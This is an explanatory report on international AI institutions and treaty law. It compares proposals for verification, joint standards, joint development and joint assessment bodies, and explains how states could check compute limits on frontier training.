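# International AI institutions that can be suspended, reviewed or replaced when they fail

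## What international AI bodies exist and what has been proposed

International AI institutions are the organisations, panels and networks through which states act together on artificial intelligence. The existing ones study the technology, align technical standards or help poorer countries to use it. Some researchers and governments want a stronger body that could inspect or limit frontier development, which means training AI models at or beyond the most capable level yet reached. As of December 2026, no such body exists, and no existing institution can order a company or government to stop training a model.

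A body with that power could fail in ways that an advisory panel cannot. Its inspectors might miss a violation, or a deadlocked council might be unable to change a rule that no longer fits the technology. Arms control, trade and environmental treaties have all had similar problems, and their record matters because a strong AI body would almost certainly rest on a treaty too.

### The parts of a treaty body

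A treaty is a written agreement that binds states, called its parties, under international law. When a treaty needs continuing work, states usually set up an organisation to do it, and most of these organisations have a similar structure. A typical example is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

All the parties meet in a conference, where each has one vote. The OPCW's conference meets every year, adopts the budget and settles general policy. Its members first try to decide matters of substance by consensus. If they have not reached it after a 24-hour delay, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide.

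The OPCW's conference of more than 190 states cannot supervise daily work, so it elects an executive council of 41 states, which serve two-year terms in seats divided by region. The council takes up suspected violations and needs two-thirds of all its members to decide a matter of substance. The technical secretariat, a permanent staff under a director-general, sits below the council and includes the inspectors. They check what states have declared, visit sites and report what they find, but the states on the council and in the conference decide how to respond.

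The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has the same three parts under slightly different names. Both organisations can also refer grave cases to the UN Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each hold a veto. This step looks weak for an AI agreement, because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could each veto action against themselves.

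With the work divided like this, one part can fail while the others carry on. Inspectors may do their job well but report to a council that cannot reach a majority. Even a united council can do little if the secretariat has lost its funding or its access to sites.

### The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980, sets the general rules for making, changing and ending treaties, including those that establish international organisations. Most of its rules are defaults that apply unless negotiators write different ones into their own agreement.

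A state that signs a treaty is normally bound by it only once it ratifies, accepts or approves the text, usually after a decision by its parliament or government. Until then, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

A party can lawfully withdraw from a treaty, which stays in force for the others, by following the treaty's exit clause or getting the consent of all parties. If there is no exit clause and not all parties consent, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. The state must then give at least twelve months' notice.

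Suspension is a temporary halt, for instance to an obligation. The main default rule, in Article 60, covers a material breach, which is roughly a violation of something essential to the treaty's purpose. The other parties can unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty, either with the violator alone or among all parties. A state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator without waiting for the rest. If one state's breach radically changes the position of every party, any of the others may suspend its own obligations, a rule that suits arms control.

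Amending a treaty can leave its parties bound by different rules. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, every party may join in negotiating an amendment, but the amendment binds only the states that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. If the parties to an AI treaty without such a provision lowered a limit on training and a third of them refused the new figure, two limits would apply at once among members of the same organisation.

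China and Russia are parties to the Vienna Convention. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, and France and India have not joined. Many of the convention's rules still bind these three states as customary law.

### Why proposals count computation

An agreement to limit AI needs something to measure. Most proposals choose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the usual kind of language model a simple approximation gives the figure:

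training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for that training run. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of that time, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 16,000 of them would need around 70 days to train the model. They would draw more than ten megawatts throughout. A project of that size needs a large building and a large electricity supply, so it is much harder to hide than a new algorithm, which can be stored in a file.

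Chips are the other usual target for controls because so few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces most of the leading AI processors. Inspectors could in principle count chips as they leave the factory and follow them to data centres. The European Union's AI Act already uses compute as a legal threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk.

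Compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed ceiling allows more capable models each year. A compute limit therefore needs a procedure for revising it, which raises the problem of amendment again.

### The UN panel and dialogue, the institutes and a European treaty

The United Nations has two AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments and other stakeholders. The General Assembly settled their terms of reference on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325 (UN, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы*, 2025, in Russian). The idea goes back to the Pact for the Future of September 2024. An English draft of the resolution (UN,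 2025) confines both bodies to non-military matters, which excludes the use of AI that states would arguably most want to watch in one another.

The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Their first report, the UN's *Предварительный доклад Независимой международной научной группы по искусственному интеллекту* (2026), appeared in July 2026. In its summary, the panel promises a "balanced" analysis, meaning one that weighs the empirical evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. The dialogue met the same month, and the two main AI powers were far apart. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), drawing on Reuters reporting, says that American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs,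 while Chinese officials presented their country's cheap, open-source models as a public good.

The General Assembly created both bodies by resolution, so states are not parties to them and have nothing to withdraw from. The Assembly could reshape or close either one with another resolution. This makes them easy to replace, although the main reason is that they have no power over anyone.

A second, looser arrangement is a network of national AI safety institutes, which are government teams that test advanced models. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first institutes after a summit in November 2023, and both have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. The international network held its first meeting in San Francisco a year after the summit. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United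 Kingdom and the United States, but not China. The institutes compare testing methods and have run joint tests. The network has no treaty, and members can stop taking part.

A binding treaty on AI exists, but it has little to do with frontier development. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. States outside Europe may join. The convention provides for a conference of the parties but no executive council or inspectors. A dissatisfied government can leave on about three months' notice, which is much quicker than changing the rules, because an amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it.

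### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The newest body is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed at its annual AI conference in 2025. For a year, no other country publicly announced that it would join. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation meant to promote cooperation and keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair".

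Press reports differ on how many members the World AI Cooperation Organization has, mainly because they date from different months. 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* lists 29 first signatories, including China: twelve Asian states, ten African, four Latin American, and Russia, Belarus and Serbia. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam signed on 30 and 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which brings the total to 37. By 9 November, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was using the current official figure of 38 founding members, as reported in *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), by the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). The extra member may have signed later, or the ministry may not have counted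 China among the original 29.

Far fewer states have ratified or accepted the agreement than have signed it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision, which 北京日报 (Beijing Daily) printed as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Guo said that China was the first state to ratify. Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported on 18 November that Russia's government had accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing.

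It is less clear whether the agreement is already in force. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect. But it gives the same date for the Russian government's own resolution, so the date may apply only to the resolution.

Russia's foreign ministry has published the founding text, as Клерк.ру also reports, and Kazakhstan put a draft out for public comment before the signing. The official announcements and press coverage focus on the organization's purposes. Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026) lists the main functions as closer alignment of technical standards, systems that work with one another, and support for open-source development. Members would cooperate for civilian purposes only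 under the Kazakh draft, according to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*. Guo spoke of practical help for countries of the Global South. None of these accounts mentions a limit on training, a right to inspect, or a clause on withdrawal, suspension or amendment. The Vienna Convention's default rules would apply to any of those last three that the agreement doesn't cover.

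WAICO depends heavily on China, which proposed it, hosts it and acts as its depositary (the government that keeps the original text and records who has joined). It is hard to see which other member would keep the organisation going if China lost interest.

The countries that have not joined WAICO matter at least as much as those that have. The Business Times' *Waico*, an opinion piece from Singapore, notes that no member of the G7 group of rich democracies and no EU state signed in July. None of the eight later signatories is a G7 or EU state, and India has not signed either. The same article argues that Western governments are wrong to dismiss WAICO as a show, since it could shape how AI is used in much of the world even without formal authority. That may well be right about standards and the spread of Chinese models, but such influence does not help with limits on frontier development,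 which would need the United States. The American and Chinese governments have kept their own channel for discussing those limits and announced a bilateral dialogue on AI on 26 September 2026.

### The calls of autumn 2026 and what the drafts leave out

Calls for a new international AI body continued after the Shanghai signing. Finland and Norway led a declaration in favour of one in the autumn of 2026, and about 400 scientists called for one in a letter that October. Neither text creates a legal duty. Governments would still have to negotiate, sign and ratify a treaty, and WAICO's progress since July suggests that ratification can be slow even for a body that requires little of its members.

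Most of the more detailed proposals come from researchers, who disagree about what the body should do. Robert Trager and colleagues propose that it certify national regulators that meet common standards. Others propose that states check one another's developers, or build frontier AI in a single jointly owned project.

Many of the drafts specify restrictions in detail but include little about how those restrictions end, as Finke pointed out in July 2026. A draft can set a precise numerical ceiling on training compute and still include no relaxation condition, meaning a condition that would loosen the ceiling once met. The drafts have a similar gap concerning the institution itself. If its council stops meeting or its largest funder leaves, someone has to decide whether the ceiling still applies and who will keep checking the data centres. The Vienna Convention has rules for states that want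 to leave a treaty or have broken one, but none for continuing inspections when the organisation responsible for them has stopped working.

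## How shared verification differs from joint standards, joint development and joint assessment

Under shared verification, states check one another's AI development against agreed rules, and each keeps its own developers. A joint standards body writes rules for national regulators to apply and checks whether they do. In a joint development project, several states own and build frontier AI together. In joint assessment, the mildest form, experts from many countries review the evidence and publish findings that governments can ignore.

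Any of these four kinds of body could have a conference, a council and a secretariat, so an organisation chart is a poor guide to what a body does. More useful questions are what its member states share, what secrets they must reveal, who can stop an AI project, what happens to states outside it, and how a failure would become apparent.

### A concrete design for each form

The most detailed text for shared verification comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless governments prevent it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Meta's largest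 Llama 3.1 model used 38 times the upper limit in 2024, so the treaty would push developers well behind the present frontier. A council, with the two countries as its initial members, would supervise a technical body led by a director-general. The paper acknowledges that neither government is ready to sign.

Trager (2026), who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed a joint standards body in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026 (carried in translation by the Greek site Zougla). He sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now, and wants a body that governments could set up within months. He models it on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and on two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO). The idea of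 certifying countries instead of companies goes back to Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023), who used the same three models.

The FATF began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration rather than a treaty. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. It puts countries whose laws and regulators fall short on a grey or black list. Banks risk enormous fines if they mishandle a risky client, so many stop doing business in blacklisted countries. In Trager's version for AI, members would write common safety standards into national law and trade AI technology only with countries that meet them. The standards might prohibit models that pose serious biological risks, require companies to accept outside safety evaluations, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision.

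An article in Fortune (2026) also favours the FATF over nuclear arms control as a model. It argues that state weapons programmes had identifiable facilities, whereas private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because frontier training runs are also hard to hide. Failures are also more tolerable in finance. The FATF can be worth having even though some laundered money always gets through, but if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, even one undetected superintelligence project would be too many.

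One example of joint development is the "Intelsat for AGI" that the philosopher William MacAskill described in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It is named after the organisation that built the first global satellite network. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. The project would aim to build AGI safely, with a monopoly that lasts long enough for it to slow down at dangerous points, and to keep any single country from controlling the result.

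The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already exchange sensitive intelligence, and probably the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join later. He does not make China a founder, because he presumes that the United States would refuse. Other governments and very large companies could buy shares, but the companies would get no votes.

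MacAskill would set the ownership shares in advance. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders 15% between them, and all countries "in good standing" 10%, while the remaining 23% would be sold in stages. The organisation would own the models but hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop them. He wants it to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, which would make the project both faster and easier to control. He calls the plan tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

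The UN's scientific panel, which publishes a yearly synthesis of existing research, is already a working example of joint assessment. Its aim, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Toward a New Multilateralism for AI*, is a shared base of evidence for AI standards and risk assessment. That evidence could settle some disputes about facts, but it would do less to resolve deep differences of interest and outlook. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* points out that governments may agree that AI is risky and still differ sharply over the risks, particularly between rich and poor countries.

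### What states share and what they must reveal

Members of the MIRI treaty would share a set of limits and the work of checking them, but not the technology itself, though the checking would still expose much of it. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a state would have to report the run's estimated size and give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both be on site to check that the code used only approved techniques. The draft forbids them to carry data away, but they would still remember what they had read. Scher and colleagues concede that verification might leak sensitive information. The prohibition on larger runs limits the damage somewhat, because inspectors would see code only from fairly small projects.

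The body Trager proposes would need far less secret information, because laws are public. It could learn whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents without sending an inspector. It would be harder to find out whether a regulator reads the reports and acts on them. The FATF faced the same problem, and since 2013 its assessors have rated how well a country's rules work in practice as well as whether they exist.

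In a joint development project, the states share nearly everything of value, including the money, chips, models and profits. The secrets stay inside one organisation, but people from many countries work there. MacAskill lists weaker information security as a disadvantage compared with an American project. The company that wins the contract would also have to disclose its methods to an organisation partly owned by foreign governments and possibly by its competitors.

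The UN panel has no right to demand information. It relies on published research and whatever governments and companies volunteer, so its knowledge of frontier development can lag well behind that of the developers.

### Who can stop an AI project

Under the MIRI draft, a run above the monitoring threshold may not begin until inspectors from both the United States and China have approved it in writing, so either side can prevent it. Stopping a run that has already begun looks less certain. The technical body can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities, but each council member can veto the body's decisions. On a literal reading, either country could cancel a pause of its own runs.

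A standards body leaves the power to stop a project with national authorities, as in aviation. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, China's regulator grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, and the American regulator, which had certified the design, followed two days later. ICAO, which sets international aviation standards, could not have ordered either of them to ground it. Other states could act before the manufacturer's own regulator did because an aircraft has to land at their airports, but a dangerous AI model may do harm abroad without any foreign regulator having a chance to refuse it entry.

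The board of Intelsat for AGI would have the most direct control, because it would run the only project allowed at the frontier. Votes would depend on ownership, so the United States could decide most ordinary questions alone. The UN panel cannot stop anything, although its findings might persuade a government to act.

### What happens to a state outside

Scher and colleagues treat non-members as a threat because a single country that continued development could defeat the purpose of the halt. Members would deny non-members AI chips and the equipment to make them. If an outsider worked towards superintelligence anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project by other means. Such a state would be under heavy pressure to join on terms written by the two most powerful members.

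Trager's proposal relies on trade restrictions for enforcement. The Netherlands could refuse to sell lithography machines to countries that fail the standards, Germany could withhold optical equipment, South Korea memory, and Japan and Taiwan the materials for making chips. This would probably work against a middle-sized country, but it is hard to imagine the Dutch government cutting off chip factories in Arizona because an American safety law fell short.

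The Bulgarian news site Actualno summarised more of Trager's argument in *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*. The United States and China hold more than four-fifths of the world's computing power for AI, and he would offer both of them permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus. He would not exempt them from the rules, but consensus would presumably let each one block a finding against itself. He thinks the body would be worth having even if they stayed out at first, because their companies need customers and supplies in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf. President Trump said in November that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to introduce joint safeguards, which gives some reason to hope that both countries would eventually join.

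MacAskill's design offers outsiders more than the other two do. An outsider that avoids unauthorised frontier training and does not attack members would receive part of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Outsiders that do not meet these conditions would lose all AI-related trade. The UN panel does not need such incentives because anyone can read its reports, including the United States, which voted against the appointment of its members.

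### How each form fails

Verification can fail without anyone outside the cheating state noticing. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. The extent of that programme became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War. A clean inspection record looks the same whether a state is honest or hides its work well. Other failures are obvious, such as when a government turns inspectors away.

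A standards body can also miss problems for years, because a country may have good laws and a weak regulator. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion passed through accounts held by foreign customers at the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank, and much of it was suspicious. Denmark belonged to the FATF throughout, but the public didn't learn the scale of the affair until 2018. An AI standards body might similarly find out about a weak regulator from a scandal or an accident.

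The members of a joint project would probably notice problems early, such as training delays, disputes between governments over who may use a model, or the largest shareholder starting to act alone. The exception is a member that runs a secret project at home while still paying its share, which is a failure of verification.

Anyone who checks the sources can find mistakes in a published assessment. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change wrongly warned that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. Outside scientists challenged the figure, and the panel acknowledged the error in January 2010. The UN's AI panel is more likely to fail by publishing accurate reports that governments don't act on.

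| | Shared verification | Joint standards | Joint development | Joint assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | Scher and colleagues | Trager | Forethought | UN scientific panel |
| **What states share** | Limits and the work of checking them | Safety rules for national law | Money, chips, models and profits | Evidence |
| **Secrets they reveal** | Training code and data | Quality of regulation, perhaps some company data | The project's methods, to fellow members | None by obligation |
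| **Who can stop an AI project** | US or Chinese inspectors before it starts, the technical body later | National regulators | The project's board | Nobody |
| **A state outside** | No AI chips, then sanctions or disruption | Less trade in AI technology | Benefits if it stays within the limit, otherwise no AI trade | Free to read the reports |
| **How failure shows** | Late, or never | A scandal or accident | Delays and open quarrels | Public errors, or neglect |

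### A standards body that sends inspectors

Trager rules out international inspections of companies, and the three organisations he uses as models do not carry them out either. ICAO's auditors visit national aviation authorities, and FATF assessors travel to countries to question officials and bankers, but these visits examine whether a regulator does its job, for instance by going through its files. An inspector who enters a data centre to measure a training run is checking what one company did, which is verification whatever the organisation is called.

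By this test, Trager's own design leans somewhat towards verification. His body could receive data from frontier developers and from the companies that provide their computing power. It would therefore hold secrets of a kind that the FATF, on which it is modelled, does not, because banks report suspicious transactions to their national authorities. If the AI body closed, someone would have to take charge of those records or destroy them. Governments could avoid the problem by sending the reports through national regulators, but they would then have to trust each regulator to pass on bad news about its own country's companies.

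Testing models before release raises the same difficulty. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that the United States and its adversaries might agree to such tests, possibly through a global standards body. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reported that he thinks this would be harder to achieve than a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses but easier than a speed limit on AI that improves itself. If the body ran the tests itself, rather than setting rules for national testers, it would need access to unreleased models, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

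One organisation can both set standards and carry out verification if it keeps the two separate. The IAEA publishes nuclear safety standards, most of them advisory, and sends review teams to power plants when governments invite them. Its safeguards inspectors work under separate agreements that give them a legal right of access. A government can therefore dispute inspections with the IAEA and still use its safety advice. If an AI body did both tasks under one mandate, a dispute over one could disrupt the other.

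### A joint project that bans its rivals

Intelsat for AGI proposes a joint development project that would need shared verification to keep its monopoly. Members would agree not to train a model above 10^27 FLOP unless the organisation approved the run and could check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research in any meaningful way. Non-members would also have to stay "verifiably" below that limit to remain in good standing. The verification system would have to reach well beyond the project's own data centres, and the draft treaty leaves open who would run it.

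The limit of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, which makes checking much easier at first. A fleet of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, working at 40% of peak speed, would need more than nine months to reach it, but only about seven hours to pass MIRI's upper limit. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in three years a rival could match today's 10^27 FLOP model with a 27th of the computation. The organisation may lower its threshold in response, and every reduction would add sites to watch.

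The organisation would also have a conflict of interest, because it would judge applications from rivals while building and selling competing models. Its largest shareholder would be the United States, so a Chinese company that applied to train a large model would have to describe its plans to an American-led competitor. The technical body in the MIRI treaty would not sell anything. A separate inspectorate, with its own budget and with staff from countries outside the project, would reduce the conflict. It could also keep checking compliance with the ban on outside training if the development project collapsed.

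### Which form is easiest to suspend

Verification is probably easier to suspend than joint development, mainly because the parties would have no common property to divide. If the United States and China suspended a verification agreement, the inspectors would go home, and each country would still have its own companies, chips and engineers.

Members of a joint project would find it much harder to separate. Half of the computing power would be in the United States, and the other members could not easily move their share of it. The staff would take home what they had learned. The models would be the hardest part to divide because they are files that can be copied. If every founder took a complete copy, there would be several frontier developers instead of one, but if a single member kept the only copy, it would gain the sole control that the project was supposed to prevent. MacAskill's shared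 off-switches and divided model weights could block a sudden seizure, but they do not settle who should own the model after the members separate.

Joint standards and joint assessment are easier to suspend than shared verification or joint development. If Trager's standards body stopped meeting, national safety laws would remain in force until governments repealed them, and only the ratings would go out of date. A suspended assessment panel would just stop publishing. Shared verification is therefore easier to suspend than joint development, but not than the other two. Only verification and joint development could directly limit what happens at the frontier.

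Even there, it applies to suspending the agreement, not the AI work. A single project can pause its training by a board vote. MacAskill wants a monopoly partly for this reason, since he thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. Under shared verification, a pause requires many separate developers to stop and inspectors to confirm that they did.

The MIRI draft treaty would also change each state's laboratories. It restricts research as well as training, so after ten years a country might have few people left with recent frontier experience. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article in Mint by members of a research group, goes further and proposes a "hardwired pause", in which factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and states phase out the existing ones. A government that left such an arrangement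 late would be legally free to train frontier models long before it was able to. A government that left the MIRI treaty early, with its chips intact, could restart almost at once, and so could its rival. In either case, foreign inspectors would still know what they had learned before the suspension.

The more serious objection is that a government cannot suspend in response to a violation until it knows about it. Until then, the violator can move ahead while the other side remains halted. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States, or 13 to 14 months if it could not learn from American progress. If both countries agreed to halt but the United States secretly continued at full speed for a year, its lead would grow to about a year and a half. If China secretly continued instead, it would take longer than six or seven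 months to catch up, because it could no longer learn what works from new American progress. A covert project in either country would probably be slower than an open one.

The Mint article gives a good reason to doubt that a cheat could get so far. Training a model well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and their owner would have to convince the world that the chips were being used for something else. This argument is strong for the violations that matter most at present, but much weaker for the MIRI treaty's own limit, which 1,000 H100 chips could break in about a month. Such a small breach would not produce a new frontier model today, but it could yield research that makes the next hidden run cheaper.

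Joint development faces the same objection, because a project that bans its rivals depends on the same checks. If its members discovered cheating, they would at least have a frontier model of their own, whereas states under a MIRI-style halt would have to restart their programmes from behind. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The right to suspend the agreement quickly would help them only if they learned of the covert project early enough to catch up.

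## How frontier AI development would be checked and where checks can fail

Inspectors looking for a covert project have to establish that the computing a state has declared follows the rules, and that the state has not kept other computing hidden. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split this work into four tasks:

- confirm that declared training runs and other jobs happened as described;
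- test whether the models, data and code meet the rules;
- make sure that declared data centres do no other large jobs on the side;
- make sure that no large data centre or scattered stock of chips is missing from the declarations.

Anyone who wants to cheat has to evade only one of these checks, so the whole system is about as effective as its weakest check. Suppose, to use invented figures, that inspectors would detect 95% of false training records but only 30% of hidden data centres. A government that wanted to cheat would build a hidden data centre, and inspectors would have close to a 30% chance of catching it.

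Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, drew on published work and 18 expert interviews. They consider only large projects, which use thousands of AI chips for several months. MIRI's draft treaty sets much lower limits, and some methods that work for large projects fail for smaller ones.

### Declaring chips and data centres

Verification starts with each state reporting its own AI chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s must be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Each state has 120 days after the treaty takes effect to locate its clusters, move them to declared sites and submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers where it has them. It must update the register at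 least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips still count until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction, because someone might repair them.

An owner could try to escape the rule by splitting a large cluster into small ones, so the draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a site, have fast data links between them or work together on the same job. This may be hard to enforce. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large training run together.

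The limit on chips supports the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP and the monitoring of those above 10^22. The treaty also sets a limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that existed when it took effect. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of many of them. Nobody can recall published weights, but governments can still try to prevent large improvements to those models.

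Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes would reach the two main limits, and suggest when inspectors should have each size under watch:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Under watch by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
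| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

An undeclared cluster at the size limit could enter the monitored range in about a week but would need two years to complete a banned run. However, the timetable allows inspectors until Day 10 to reach a cluster of 5,000 chips, which could finish a banned run in just over two days. The two-year figure for the smallest clusters also seems inconsistent with the 120 days in the treaty's text.

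The European Union, the United States and China all have measures under which AI developers report on their own systems, according to the United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The brief concludes that such reports do not replace outside checks.

### Confirming where the chips are

The simplest way to confirm a declaration is to send inspectors to the data centre to count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Inspectors can also compare the chips' serial numbers with the sales records of the few companies that make AI chips. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that governments could start such inspections immediately if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in.

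A less intrusive method would have each chip prove its location. The chip would hold a secret cryptographic key, and servers around the world would send it a question and time the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply received within ten milliseconds of sending the question means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer, so using several servers can narrow down where the chip is.

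This method fails if the owner extracts the key. A cheap computer at the declared address could then respond in place of a chip that is somewhere else. The record of hardware security is not encouraging. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel security module in 2020. A flaw built into a chip is often impossible to repair. In their example, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

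### Establishing what the chips compute

A chip in the right place may still be used for forbidden work. The MIRI treaty restricts training but permits inference, which means running a finished model for its users. Inspectors have to tell the two apart, preferably without seeing the users' data or the model's weights.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer could in principle cover all four of the inspectors' tasks on its own, so anyone cheating would have to defeat every layer in use.

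| Layer | How it would work | State in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Chips keep signed records of what they have run | Existing features probably too easy to break |
| **Network taps** | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needed design and testing |
| **Analogue sensors** | Meters record power use and other physical signs, which trusted computers compare with the declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
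| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff report violations through protected channels | Nearly ready, effect uncertain |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready, effect uncertain |
| **National intelligence** | States use spies, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Already in use, but hard for others to check |

Network taps can distinguish training from inference by how much data the chips send. During training, chips constantly exchange large volumes of corrections to the model, called gradients, whereas a chatbot answering questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to block training as well as detect it. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would carry enough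 data for text, but not enough for a large training run across many groups. The method requires physical access and only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors never have to read any code. It would be less effective if researchers found ways to train with much less communication, which is one reason the MIRI treaty bans research into such methods.

The sensors support compute accounting. Inspectors estimate how much work the chips did in a month and subtract the work the operator declared. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden run, the site passes. Declared jobs that run unusually slowly, or power use beyond what those jobs need, suggest that the chips are also doing undeclared work.

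This bookkeeping is much better at detecting large violations than small ones. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the banned run would use less than 4% of them. If the sensors could account for only 95% of the month's work (an invented figure), the run could be hidden in the remaining 5%. In a centre with 100,000 chips, it would use only 0.4% of the month's chip-hours. A project of the size Baker and colleagues have in mind, such as 5,000 chips for three months, would be very hard to miss because it would occupy half of the smaller centre throughout.

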